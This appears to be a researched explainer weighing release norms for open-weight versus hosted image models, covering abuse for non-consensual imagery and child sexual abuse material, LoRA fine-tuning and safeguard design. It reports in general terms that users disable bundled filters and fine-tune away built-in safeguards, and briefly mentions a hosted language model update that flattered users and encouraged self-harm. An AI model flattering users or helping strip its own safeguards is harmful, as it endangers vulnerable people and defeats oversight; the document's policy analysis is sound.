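# Should open-weight image models be held to different release norms than hosted image services?

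## How image models are released, altered and misused

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description. Since 2022 developers have offered such models to the public in two main ways. Some run a hosted service, keeping the model on their own servers and letting customers reach it through an app or an API, a connection by which other software sends requests. Others release an open-weight model, publishing the trained model as files that anyone can download, run and alter. A company that runs a hosted service can check every request and finished picture, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once someone runs a downloaded copy. People have used models of both kinds to make sexual images of real adults without their consent and sexual abuse images of children. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether the same rules should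 govern the release of both.

### The parts of an image model

According to *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026), most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image. A typical one has three parts. The text encoder converts a request into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The denoising network, guided by those numbers, removes some of the noise at each of several steps until a coherent image remains. The network works on a compressed version of the image to save computation, and the image decoder expands the result into pixels.

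The denoising network learns to do this from captioned pictures. For each one, the training program compresses the picture into an array z and mixes in random noise ε, giving zₜ = aₜz + bₜε, where a higher noise level t means less picture and more noise. The network takes zₜ, t and the caption c and estimates the noise as f(zₜ, t, c). The program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the squared error ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c)‖². (Some newer models estimate a closely related quantity instead.) After many millions of these adjustments, the network can build a picture from noise alone. What it can depict depends heavily on the pictures it was trained on, so some developers remove sexual images before training.

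A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and a modest amount of code has a working copy of the model. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), Black Forest Labs' announcement of an open-weight model of that name, reports that the image generator has 5.6 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 11.2 gigabytes, and a compressed version runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a model with a different design, which predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, before a decoder turns the pieces into pixels. This model also consists of weights that a developer can keep private or publish.

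Most leading models can now edit a photograph that the user supplies with a written request, as well as generate new pictures. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026), for example, describes a model that changes only the pixels in an area the user brushes over. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference pictures at once, which helps a retailer show the same product in many settings. Editing also changes who is exposed to abuse, because the model takes the face from the supplied photograph. A model that works from text alone can reproduce only the faces of people it learned in training, who are more likely to be celebrities.

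### Five forms of access

Several release arrangements fall between a fully hosted service and a file that anyone may use for any purpose, and they differ in who can control the model in practice.

| Form of access | Who sees requests | Who can add filters | Who can ban users | Who can patch the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for all users at once | Developer |
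| Hosted service with fine-tuning | Developer, who also sees the customer's training images | Developer | Developer | Developer, though customised versions may need new training | Developer, customised versions included |
| Hosted open model | The host | The host, if it chooses | The host, on its own site | The host, for its own copy | The host, for its own copy |
| Downloadable weights, restrictive licence | Only the user | The user, who can also remove them | Nobody, though the developer can end a licence | The user, who can ignore the developer's new versions | Nobody, though the developer can demand deletion |
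| Downloadable weights, permissive licence | Only the user | The user, who can also remove them | Nobody | The user, who can ignore the developer's new versions | Nobody, once copies exist |

The developer of a hosted service can intervene at several points. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers (programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden) that examine the written request before generation begins. Further checks cover any picture the user uploads and the finished image before the user receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a later version that keeps these safeguards and adds others, and reports that classifiers are also used on the training data. OpenAI can check requests and outputs only because they pass through its computers.

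Some hosted services also offer fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples to change what it produces. The customer uploads the examples and the company does the training, so the company can inspect the examples first. The altered model stays on the company's servers, where its filters can remain in place. However, a customer's training may weaken restraints that the developer built into the model itself.

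A hosted open model is an open-weight model that a third party runs as a web service. The host can see users' requests and the developer can't, but there are no filters unless the host installs them. Contracts can give the developer some control over how the model is used. Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* require a business that builds FLUX into its own product to bind its users to an enforceable agreement and an acceptable use policy. A model can also be available in several forms at once. Black Forest Labs sells access to FLUX 3 Image Klein through its own API and also publishes the weights, so it supervises use through the API but not use of downloaded copies.

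Restrictive licences vary widely in their terms. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* makes weights freely available for non-commercial, non-production use. For other uses, businesses can accept the company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, which require them to supply usage data, such as the number of images they generate, and to delete the model and everything derived from it when the licence ends. NVIDIA's Open Model License ends a user's rights if the user disables a safety guardrail without replacing it with a substantially similar one.

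Such terms give the developer a claim against a licensee it can identify, so a company with customers and assets has much more reason to take them seriously than someone working anonymously at home. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call usage terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. Registration before download can record who obtained a model, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, but it cannot constrain what that person does with it afterwards.

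A developer that chooses a permissive licence also gives up most of its contractual claim on users. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that some model developers use, lets anyone run, alter, sell and redistribute the work on light conditions such as keeping the licence notice. Under either a restrictive or a permissive licence, a user who downloads the model has technical control of the whole system, including any filter supplied with the weights. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open-weight image model of this generation, with a classifier meant to block sexual images, and Kamachee and colleagues report that users could trivially disable it. The choice of licence therefore matters mainly for companies and websites that operate openly, and much less for private misuse.

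### The main models in late 2026

The leading hosted models include Google's Nano Banana 2.1, OpenAI's Images 2.6, released on November 4, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3.1 Image, released on December 3. OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its image tools are used to make 4 billion pictures a week. The main open-weight models include FLUX 3 Image Klein and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, which has 7 billion parameters. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026) reports that Alibaba's model runs on consumer hardware and requires a separate licence for commercial use. Two more open-weight models followed in November, H3-Image from the Chinese company MiniMax and Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B. gen-ai.news' *MiniMax H3-Image* (2026) describes H3-Image as a single model for generation and editing, and Faisal reports that Nvidia's model is for non-commercial research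 and evaluation only. Open-weight models can rival some hosted ones in quality. In its own tests, Black Forest Labs rated FLUX 3 Image Klein above Ideogram V4.5, a hosted competitor.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Once people have the weights, they can fine-tune the model themselves. An illustrator might do this to get images in a consistent house style, and a film studio might do it to keep a character's face the same from scene to scene. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces a new file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) achieves much of the same effect with a far smaller file.

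The weights of one layer of a network form a matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W untouched and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The altered layer then uses

W′ = W + BA.

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but its rank is at most r, which means it can shift the layer's output along at most r independent directions. The person training the add-on chooses a small r. This is usually enough because the original model can already render light, perspective and texture, so the add-on has to record only a difference.

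A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 parameters. With r = 16, the LoRA matrices B and A together hold 131,072, or 1/128 as many. If all 5.6 billion parameters of FLUX 3 Image Klein were in matrices of this size, a LoRA covering all of them would take up about 88 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 11.2 gigabytes for the model. An 88-megabyte file is easy to upload, copy or send through a messaging app.

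A LoRA add-on does nothing without the model it modifies, but the two can be distributed separately. A website can offer a LoRA without hosting the base model, and anyone who already has the base model needs only the small file. Mai and colleagues note that people can train LoRAs from a few images on consumer hardware, and that an add-on can turn a general-purpose model into one that specialises in abusive material. Developers promote easy adaptation as a benefit. Black Forest Labs published a version of FLUX 3 Image Klein expressly for fine-tuning, with LoRA support from the first day. The mathematics is the same whether the training images show a brand of shoe or a particular woman's face, so a developer cannot easily permit one use and prevent the other.

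### Abusive images and the people they harm

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real, identifiable adult, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of someone under eighteen. Consent is irrelevant to whether an image is CSAM, and some jurisdictions include wholly synthetic images in which no real child appears. Nudification means altering a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear undressed. The result is NCII if the subject is an adult who did not consent, and can be CSAM if the subject is a child.

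NCII is harder to recognise than it sounds because it must depict a real person. An edited photograph may retain its subject's real likeness, but for pictures generated entirely from text, Mai and colleagues find no settled answer to how closely a face must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. Terminology also varies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the term for AI-generated NCII to threats to make or share such images for money. It avoids the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because, as activists have argued, "pornography" falsely implies consent.

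The victims are disproportionately women and girls. Ding and colleagues list psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and describe a wider effect in which victims retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment. They cite a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, an advocacy group, which found tens of thousands of such images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. The face-swapping models of the 2010s produced less convincing pictures but still severely harmed the people in them. Ding and colleagues draw this account from earlier research and advocates' reports, while their own work maps the technology, so their paper is better evidence that these harms exist than of how often each occurs.

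Synthetic CSAM can harm people who are not recognisable in the output. Some offenders train or fine-tune models on images of real abuse, so even a picture of an invented child may depend on those images. Mai and colleagues write that this training victimises the survivors again.

### From developer to user

Few people who misuse an open-weight model deal directly with its developer. Kamachee and colleagues traced how video models reach these users, and they see the pattern of image models repeating. A developer trains a model and uploads it to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where people exchange models and add-ons. Modifiers download it, fine-tune it and upload the results, which others may alter again. Application builders then put one of these modified models behind a simple website or app. The user uploads a photograph and may know nothing about the model that processes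 it. People with technical skill can skip the application and run a downloaded model at home. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and model-sharing sites as bottlenecks, where one company's decision affects many people further along the chain.

In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted service. It had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it checked requests and outputs and suspended suspicious accounts. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on loosely curated web data that contained sexual images and some child sexual abuse material. In September, a new personalisation method let users teach a model one person's appearance from three to five pictures. Abuse had centred on celebrities, but users could now target anyone who had a few photographs online. Communities devoted to making non-consensual intimate images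 (NCII) formed within months. Researchers did get some sexual content out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make NCII of particular people. The contrast suggests that publishing weights contributed to the abuse, but it cannot isolate that effect because the two developers also made different choices about training data.

Not every case of abuse involves a model-sharing site. Ding and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, users of X used Grok, xAI's hosted service, to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. They sort the technologies behind non-consensual intimate imagery into eleven categories, of which models are only one. Training datasets and user interfaces also help people create the images. Distribution channels spread them, while search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and online communities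 help people find the tools. Developer platforms and other service providers keep the tools running, and payment processors let their owners earn money from them.

### What the norms cover

Release norms here include laws, contract terms, industry codes and companies' own policies. Some apply before release, when a developer decides what to remove from the training data, how to test for abusive uses and whether to publish the weights. Others apply to those who host models. A model-sharing site can screen uploads and remove add-ons made for abuse, and a company that runs a hosted open model can filter requests. Still others apply after someone finds harm, and cover reporting it, taking down images, and patching or withdrawing the model. Some of these duties are already law.

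The same rule can impose very different burdens on developers of hosted and open-weight models. If developers had to withdraw harmful models, OpenAI could switch off access on its own servers, but Alibaba would have no way to remove Qwen-Image-2.1 from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

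## The case for stricter norms on open weights

People who want stricter norms for open-weight models start from this difference in what a developer can still do after release. For sexual images, Kamachee and colleagues make the most detailed version of the argument. Two child-protection organisations share much of it: the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, and Thorn, an American nonprofit that develops child-safety technology and guidance for companies. Their reasoning comes down to six steps:

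1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them.
2. It cannot see how people use the copies they download.
3. Users can switch off any filter supplied with the weights, and the developer can rarely enforce a licence against someone working in private.
4. The developer therefore controls only the safeguards that it builds into the model before release.
5. If those safeguards are poor, some people will predictably use the model to make NCII and CSAM.
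6. A developer that can foresee serious harm, and can reduce it at reasonable cost, has a duty to do so.

On this view, a developer needs to do more before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service, because it cannot make up for an omission once the weights are public.

### What a developer gives up on release

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI language models to show why recall matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. At most, it could have removed the model from the main websites, which would have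 made new copies much harder to obtain.

Mistakes in training data also persist in open-weight image models after the data is corrected. LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned web images, appeared in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers published a corrected version in August 2024. By then many developers, including Stability AI, had trained models on the original. Kamachee and colleagues report that people still commonly use the Stable Diffusion models trained on it.

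A developer who cannot see users' requests cannot identify abusive users or learn which safeguards are failing. Some offenders choose their tools for this reason. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes dark web forums whose members warn each other against hosted models because a company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted models. The IWF concludes that open models remain the tool of choice for offenders who generate CSAM. This is good evidence about organised offenders who value anonymity, but not about, for example, a teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to an app.

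Safeguards inside a model are harder to remove than a separate filter, but Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so a developer can only hope to make removal difficult. Kamachee and colleagues think a partial barrier is still worthwhile because many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill. However, one skilled person can remove a safeguard and upload the altered model for everyone else. The safeguard will then stop unskilled users only if model-sharing sites take such uploads down, which is partly why Kamachee and colleagues want duties for those sites as well as for developers.

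### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

The main historical evidence for this view is the contrast between OpenAI's hosted DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's open-weight Stable Diffusion 1. Kamachee and colleagues report that, in addition to its data filtering, checks and account suspensions, OpenAI had outside testers look for weaknesses, blocked celebrities' names and required users to register and state their intentions. It also admitted users gradually, from an initial 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users to more than 1.5 million by September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Stability AI relied on a licence, a user agreement and its removable filter. It had run a beta test, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the testers had looked for NCII risks.

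BigDATAwire (2022) reports OpenAI's own figures on misuse of DALL-E 2 in its first weeks, when users had made more than 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible policy violations, and OpenAI confirmed 30% of those flags. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, under a policy that also covered violence and politics. OpenAI was still choosing its users then, so the figures are a poor guide to misuse at full scale.

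There are no comparable figures for Stable Diffusion, because private users do not report to Stability AI. The evidence comes from the images and altered models that people shared. The IWF's analysts first saw AI-generated CSAM in spring 2023, when it was obviously flawed. Within about six months, they were struggling to tell such images from photographs (IWF, 2023). Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) reports that offenders who made new images of known victims mainly used widely shared models, which they fine-tuned on existing abuse images. Reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. That increase is weaker evidence, because the reports also cover material such as grooming guides and the totals do not show which models people used.

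The contrast shows that a capable image model could reach 1.5 million people without any known large-scale use for NCII. OpenAI used all its measures at once, so it is impossible to tell from this contrast which was responsible. The evidence is also uneven, because OpenAI could count violations on its own service and decide what to publish, while researchers could find altered versions of Stable Diffusion on public websites.

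Part of the difference comes from publishing the weights. The personalisation method that let people target private individuals requires training the model further, which DALL-E 2's users could not do. But the abuse depended on both this further training and Stable Diffusion's ability to produce sexual images, which came from its original training data. Separating the two factors requires other cases, such as Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released openly after filtering its data, and Grok, a hosted service with weak safeguards.

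### The norms they propose

Most of the proposed norms apply before release, and the most basic concerns training data. Thorn asks all developers to find and remove CSAM. It asks only developers of open models to also keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, because a model may combine the two even if it was not trained on images of abuse. Other guidelines, such as checking requests and outputs and acting against abusive users, apply only to companies with closed models. Thorn wrote the guidelines with companies that included Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai, whose businesses are built on open models. Kamachee and colleagues go further on training data and recommend filtering out sexual images in general.

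Filtering may leave a model with some unwanted abilities, so Kamachee and colleagues also recommend post-training suppression, which means training the finished model further to remove them. Like Casper and colleagues, they want methods that still work after users fine-tune the model.

Open-weight models also need a different kind of safety test. In an ordinary test, people send requests to a model and examine its outputs, which fairly imitates how someone might abuse a hosted service. Casper and colleagues want testers to fine-tune an open-weight model as an abuser would and measure how much effort it takes to restore harmful abilities. They know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before release.

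A tester who produces an illegal image while testing for CSAM may also commit an offence. The IWF (2025) welcomed a British government proposal for a legal defence that would cover developers and approved organisations. Thorn suggests testing indirectly, by checking separately whether a model can depict adult sexual content and whether it can depict realistic children. A model that does both well may be able to combine them, though Thorn notes that researchers do not fully understand when models can do this.

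Staged release means widening access in steps, for example by first offering a model through an API, fixing the problems that appear, and then publishing the weights. Thorn expects only an incremental benefit from this, but a significant one from cleaning data and testing. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged release may burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

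The last proposal is public reporting, so that outsiders can judge what a developer did. Thorn recommends a child-safety section in each model card, the short document that describes a model. Current practice falls well short of this. Kamachee and colleagues looked for safeguards against sexual misuse in the English-language documents for ten popular open-weight video models, and wrote to the developers. They found the following:

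| Safeguard | Models whose developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 of 10 |
| Post-training suppression | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model's ability to produce sexual content | 2 of 10 |
| Testing that ability after fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |

The developers of one model, CogVideoX, mentioned filtering and testing only in a brief email reply. Developers may have done more than they disclosed, but the most common measure was a licence term, which they can hardly enforce against private users.

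Some companies report to Thorn. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers eleven that have signed up to its principles, including Stability AI, Google and OpenAI, but not Black Forest Labs or Alibaba, which make two of the main open-weight image models. Thorn does not audit the information that the companies supply.

### Better safeguards or a ban

Most people who hold this view object to poorly safeguarded releases but do not want to ban open weights. Kamachee and colleagues write that open-weight models support safety research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that developers can greatly reduce NCII without a ban. The IWF also recognises the models' value for legitimate research. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) asks companies to give open-weight models the same safeguards as closed ones, including clean data and documented testing, and to invest in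 research on the risks specific to open weights.

Some of their proposals could still keep particular models from being open. If a model fails a child-safety assessment and its developer cannot fix it, Thorn recommends offering it only as a hosted service. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) calls for compulsory testing to ensure that AI systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". Read literally, this would rule out all capable open-weight image models, since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), published the same day, calls for compulsory safeguards that would make abuse harder. An open-weight model could meet that standard, but lawmakers would have to decide how difficult the safeguards must make abuse.

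### Foreseeable harm and the developer's duty

There is good evidence that this kind of misuse was foreseeable before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Ding and colleagues describe how Reddit users made dozens of fake nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping model in December 2017. DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures from photographs of women, later had more than 95,000 active users. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI explains that it filtered its data because the model would otherwise have learned to produce explicit images on request, and might have done so by accident. In its 2022 risk document, quoted in an AI Incident Database article, OpenAI also warned that demonstrating DALL-E 2 could encourage others to invest in similar technology. It was harder to predict how quickly people would learn to target private individuals, since the personalisation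 method came out a month after Stable Diffusion. Developers who have released models since then have had that example to learn from.

The weakest step in the argument is from foreseeing harm to having a duty to prevent it. Someone who makes NCII with a downloaded model chooses to do so, and the developer may have forbidden it. Camera makers can also foresee that some customers will take abusive pictures, yet few people blame them for it. Common-law courts usually require more than foreseeability before they hold one party liable for another's deliberate wrong. An open-weight model may also pass through several people who alter it before it reaches the abuser. Ding and colleagues note that several American states criminalise the creation of AI-generated intimate images without clearly defining who in this chain counts as a creator.

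Kamachee and colleagues can answer the objection because they criticise only developers who train a photorealistic model without effective filtering, omit adequate safeguards after training and then publish the weights. The abuser is no less responsible, but these developers are also at fault for leaving out available precautions. A camera maker has no practical way to stop its cameras from taking abusive pictures, whereas the developer of an image model can leave sexual images out of the training data and still serve retailers and illustrators. One decision by the developer also affects everyone who uses the model, while the police have to pursue abusers one at a time.

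Arkansas has written a similar idea into law. Its Act 827 of 2025, which Kamachee and colleagues quote, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Stability AI has since voluntarily accepted part of the responsibility by committing, in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, to evaluate models for child safety before release.

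This answer is persuasive, but it supports only a duty of reasonable care, and what is reasonable depends on each safeguard's benefits and drawbacks. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs much the same abilities to produce NCII as to produce consensual sexual images, which some countries may protect as free expression. Thorn warns that excessive filtering could weaken a model's unrelated abilities. A safeguard may also achieve less if abusers can switch to a model that is already available. Skipping an effective filter with few drawbacks is therefore hard to defend, but a developer that filtered its data, tested the model under fine-tuning and published the results is much less to blame if someone later retrains the model for abuse.

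## The case against heavier duties on open weights

Opponents of heavier duties accept that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and conclude that the law should not impose duties that depend on that control. If developers had to answer for everything people did with downloaded copies, the only safe way to comply would be to stop publishing weights, which would hurt everyone who uses open models lawfully.

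Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make a careful version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other people adapt, such as Stable Diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to establish how much harm a release adds before restricting it, and to act where the harm is easiest to stop. The paper's 25 authors include employees of Hugging Face, Meta and GitHub, companies with an interest in open models. Another co-author, Stella Biderman, later co-wrote Kamachee and colleagues' case for better safeguards, so the two camps overlap.

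### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If H₁ is the expected harm with the release and H₀ the expected harm without it, the marginal risk is H₁ − H₀. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it, and work through them for digitally altered NCII:

| Step | What the assessor establishes | Findings for NCII |
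|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of the harm occurs without open models | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already made it possible. People used one bot on the messaging app Telegram to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | The older tools are widespread and run on home computers, but social media companies can remove images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns |
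| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add despite those defences | Users can fine-tune a model on a specific person, non-experts can then use the result, and guardrails are easy to get around. Several real incidents have caused clear harm |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could reduce the added harm | Preventing the spread of base models is generally not feasible, because many run on a phone or laptop. Cracking down on models tailored for NCII is feasible and warranted |
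| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | Safeguards in future models will not stop misuse of those already released, and abusers can move to small, encrypted or dark web platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk at present" for NCII and that plausible defences "seem hard". Their general finding is much more favourable to openness: the evidence of marginal risk is weak for several kinds of misuse. For example, they rate the marginal risk from automated detection of software flaws as low, partly because defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws.

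The common analogy between open models and the hacking tools that security professionals publish is weaker for image models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists held by Mozilla and Columbia University in November 2024, makes this comparison. Most security professionals think publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. But a woman whose photograph someone has altered cannot use the image model to protect herself. At best, open models help her indirectly, by letting researchers build better detectors and safeguards.

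Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. In 2022, Stable Diffusion let people do much more than they could with a photo editor. Another open model of similar ability would probably add little in late 2026, because abusers already have many alternatives. Suppose 1,000 people would make NCII with any of five equally good models. Withdrawing one model would stop none of them, so each model's marginal risk is zero, but withdrawing all five would stop all 1,000. If every developer compares its model only with those already available, each release can look harmless while the total harm remains large.

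Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company assessed the marginal risk of its releases by hiring an outside firm, Cinder, to run the same abuse tests on its FLUX.2 models and on rival open-weight models. The FLUX.2 models did much better. That is a good reason to prefer them to their rivals, but it does not show how much risk the company would have avoided by offering FLUX.2 only as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues' framework also allows for a comparison with hosted release, provided the assessor checks how well the hosted service's safeguards work.

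Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it includes no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits.

### Duties that open developers can and cannot meet

Kapoor and colleagues write that duties for downstream use are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet. They give liability and watermarking proposals as examples. A developer can add a watermark to the images its model produces, but cannot make sure that every altered copy still adds one.

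This is a persuasive objection to any rule that requires monitoring, recall or a guarantee against misuse. It is much weaker against the norms Kamachee and colleagues propose. A developer can meet most of those before release by filtering data, testing the model after fine-tuning and reporting the results. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want open developers to disclose which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others.

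Duties before release can still be hard to meet. François and colleagues report that open-source projects often struggle to filter child sexual abuse material out of image datasets because they lack the tools and expertise. Black Forest Labs filters out this material through a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation. A university group might need similar help, and a rule that didn't account for that could leave open development to large companies.

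François and colleagues also argue that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters and monitoring, and that application developers are often the last people involved in making it safe. This makes sense for a business that wants its product to be safe, but someone making NCII at home also builds the system and leaves the filters out.

A more useful distinction of theirs is between a general-purpose model, which they compare to a hammer that people can misuse, and a system designed to do harm, which they compare to a weapon. On this view, regulators should concentrate on add-ons made for abuse, which is also what Kapoor and colleagues recommend for NCII. Hugging Face's rules similarly forbid sexual content "created without explicit consent". Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes the company's executives as calling non-consensual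 deepfake pornography "massively harmful" and writing that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". Shared responsibility is a fair reason not to blame the original developer for everything, but it does not excuse a website that hosts add-ons in breach of its own rules. In July 2025, Hugging Face removed only some of the add-ons that Transformer had reported to it.

### How much openness contributes

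The benefits of open weights, like the risks, should be compared with those of hosted services. A benefit counts in favour of open weights only if people could not get it from a hosted service.

The best evidence concerns research. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, and repeat experiments after a company retires the hosted version. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the most advanced ones. Researchers also need weights to develop post-training suppression, one of the main safeguards that supporters of stricter norms want.

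Auditors cannot learn everything they need from weights alone. Researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B because they could inspect the dataset, and Stable Diffusion's weights would not have revealed it so directly. Kapoor and colleagues cite the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers of major open models tended to disclose more than developers of closed ones. But the developers of ten open-weight video models said almost nothing about sexual misuse.

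Running a model locally has a privacy benefit. Kapoor and colleagues mention healthcare and finance, where organisations may be unable to send confidential material to another company. A designer working on an unreleased product has the same concern. The size of this benefit is hard to estimate, and the same privacy attracts offenders who avoid hosted services.

Open weights also give artists more control. An illustrator can train a LoRA on her own drawings and keep using the same version for years, whereas the developer of a hosted service can change or withdraw a model at any time. People clearly want to customise models. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's own report that people trained 446,000 LoRAs through its site in 2024, but that figure covers original art styles, adult content and add-ons made for abuse, so it measures activity rather than benefit. Other popular figures have the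 same weakness. Black Forest Labs says that people have downloaded its founders' models more than 400 million times, and François and colleagues report that the number of generative AI repositories on Hugging Face grew from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024.

The main benefit of open weights for small firms is lower cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A firm that starts from an open model avoids that expense. But it could also pay for a hosted service, so its saving is the difference between hosting fees and the cost of running its own copy. That saving may be large for a firm that generates millions of pictures and nothing for one that generates a few hundred. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group,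 says that open-weight models lower costs across industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A survey by the investment firm a16z, cited by François and colleagues, found that 46% of leaders at Fortune 500 companies strongly preferred open-source models. Those companies are among America's largest, so the survey is weak evidence about small firms.

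Large firms may neglect languages and artistic styles with few paying customers. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who customised open language models to improve their performance in different languages. By analogy, an enthusiast could train an add-on for an open image model to produce a regional style of embroidery that large developers had overlooked. LoRA makes this possible with little computing power, but the case for such benefits rests on examples, not on any measurement of how many people benefit.

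The evidence on competition is also thin. Black Forest Labs, a small company, competes with much larger ones partly by giving models away, but it is a single case. Kapoor and colleagues call the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented". They add that firms may choose a particular model for its quality rather than its openness, and that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

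### Lawful sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues value open weights partly because they let more people decide what a model may produce. A hosted service applies one company's rules to all its users, and often forbids sexual images that are legal. According to Kamachee and colleagues, xAI's Grok Imagine is unusual among leading hosted video generators because the company deliberately lets it produce sexual content. An adult who wants to make erotic art about invented characters, or sexual images of a consenting partner, may have few good options other than an open model.

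The free-expression argument is that the state should not prevent lawful uses of open image models because other people abuse the same tools. It has some force because lawful and abusive images require very similar abilities, so a legal duty to remove those abilities from every open model would restrict both.

The argument applies mainly to legal requirements. A company that leaves sexual images out of its training data is making an editorial choice, and nobody has a right to a model that can produce them. Adults could still fine-tune a filtered model on pictures of consenting performers, or use a hosted service that checks ages and refuses photographs of other people. But fine-tuning takes skill, and a hosted service might keep records of its customers' sexual interests.

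A narrower rule, such as Thorn's, which keeps images of children apart from adult sexual content, would reduce the risk of CSAM without ending lawful adult use. But it would not protect adults from NCII, because the model could still combine a real woman's face with a sexual image.

It is hard to tell how much lawful expression is at stake, because public statistics do not separate sexual images made with consent from those made without it. For this reason, Kamachee and colleagues count all sexual content as a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery. They also cite research describing non-consensual practices as characteristic of the current market for AI-generated sexual content. Free expression is therefore a good reason to keep filters and laws narrow, but a weak reason to release a model with no safeguards against depicting real people.

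### United States policy

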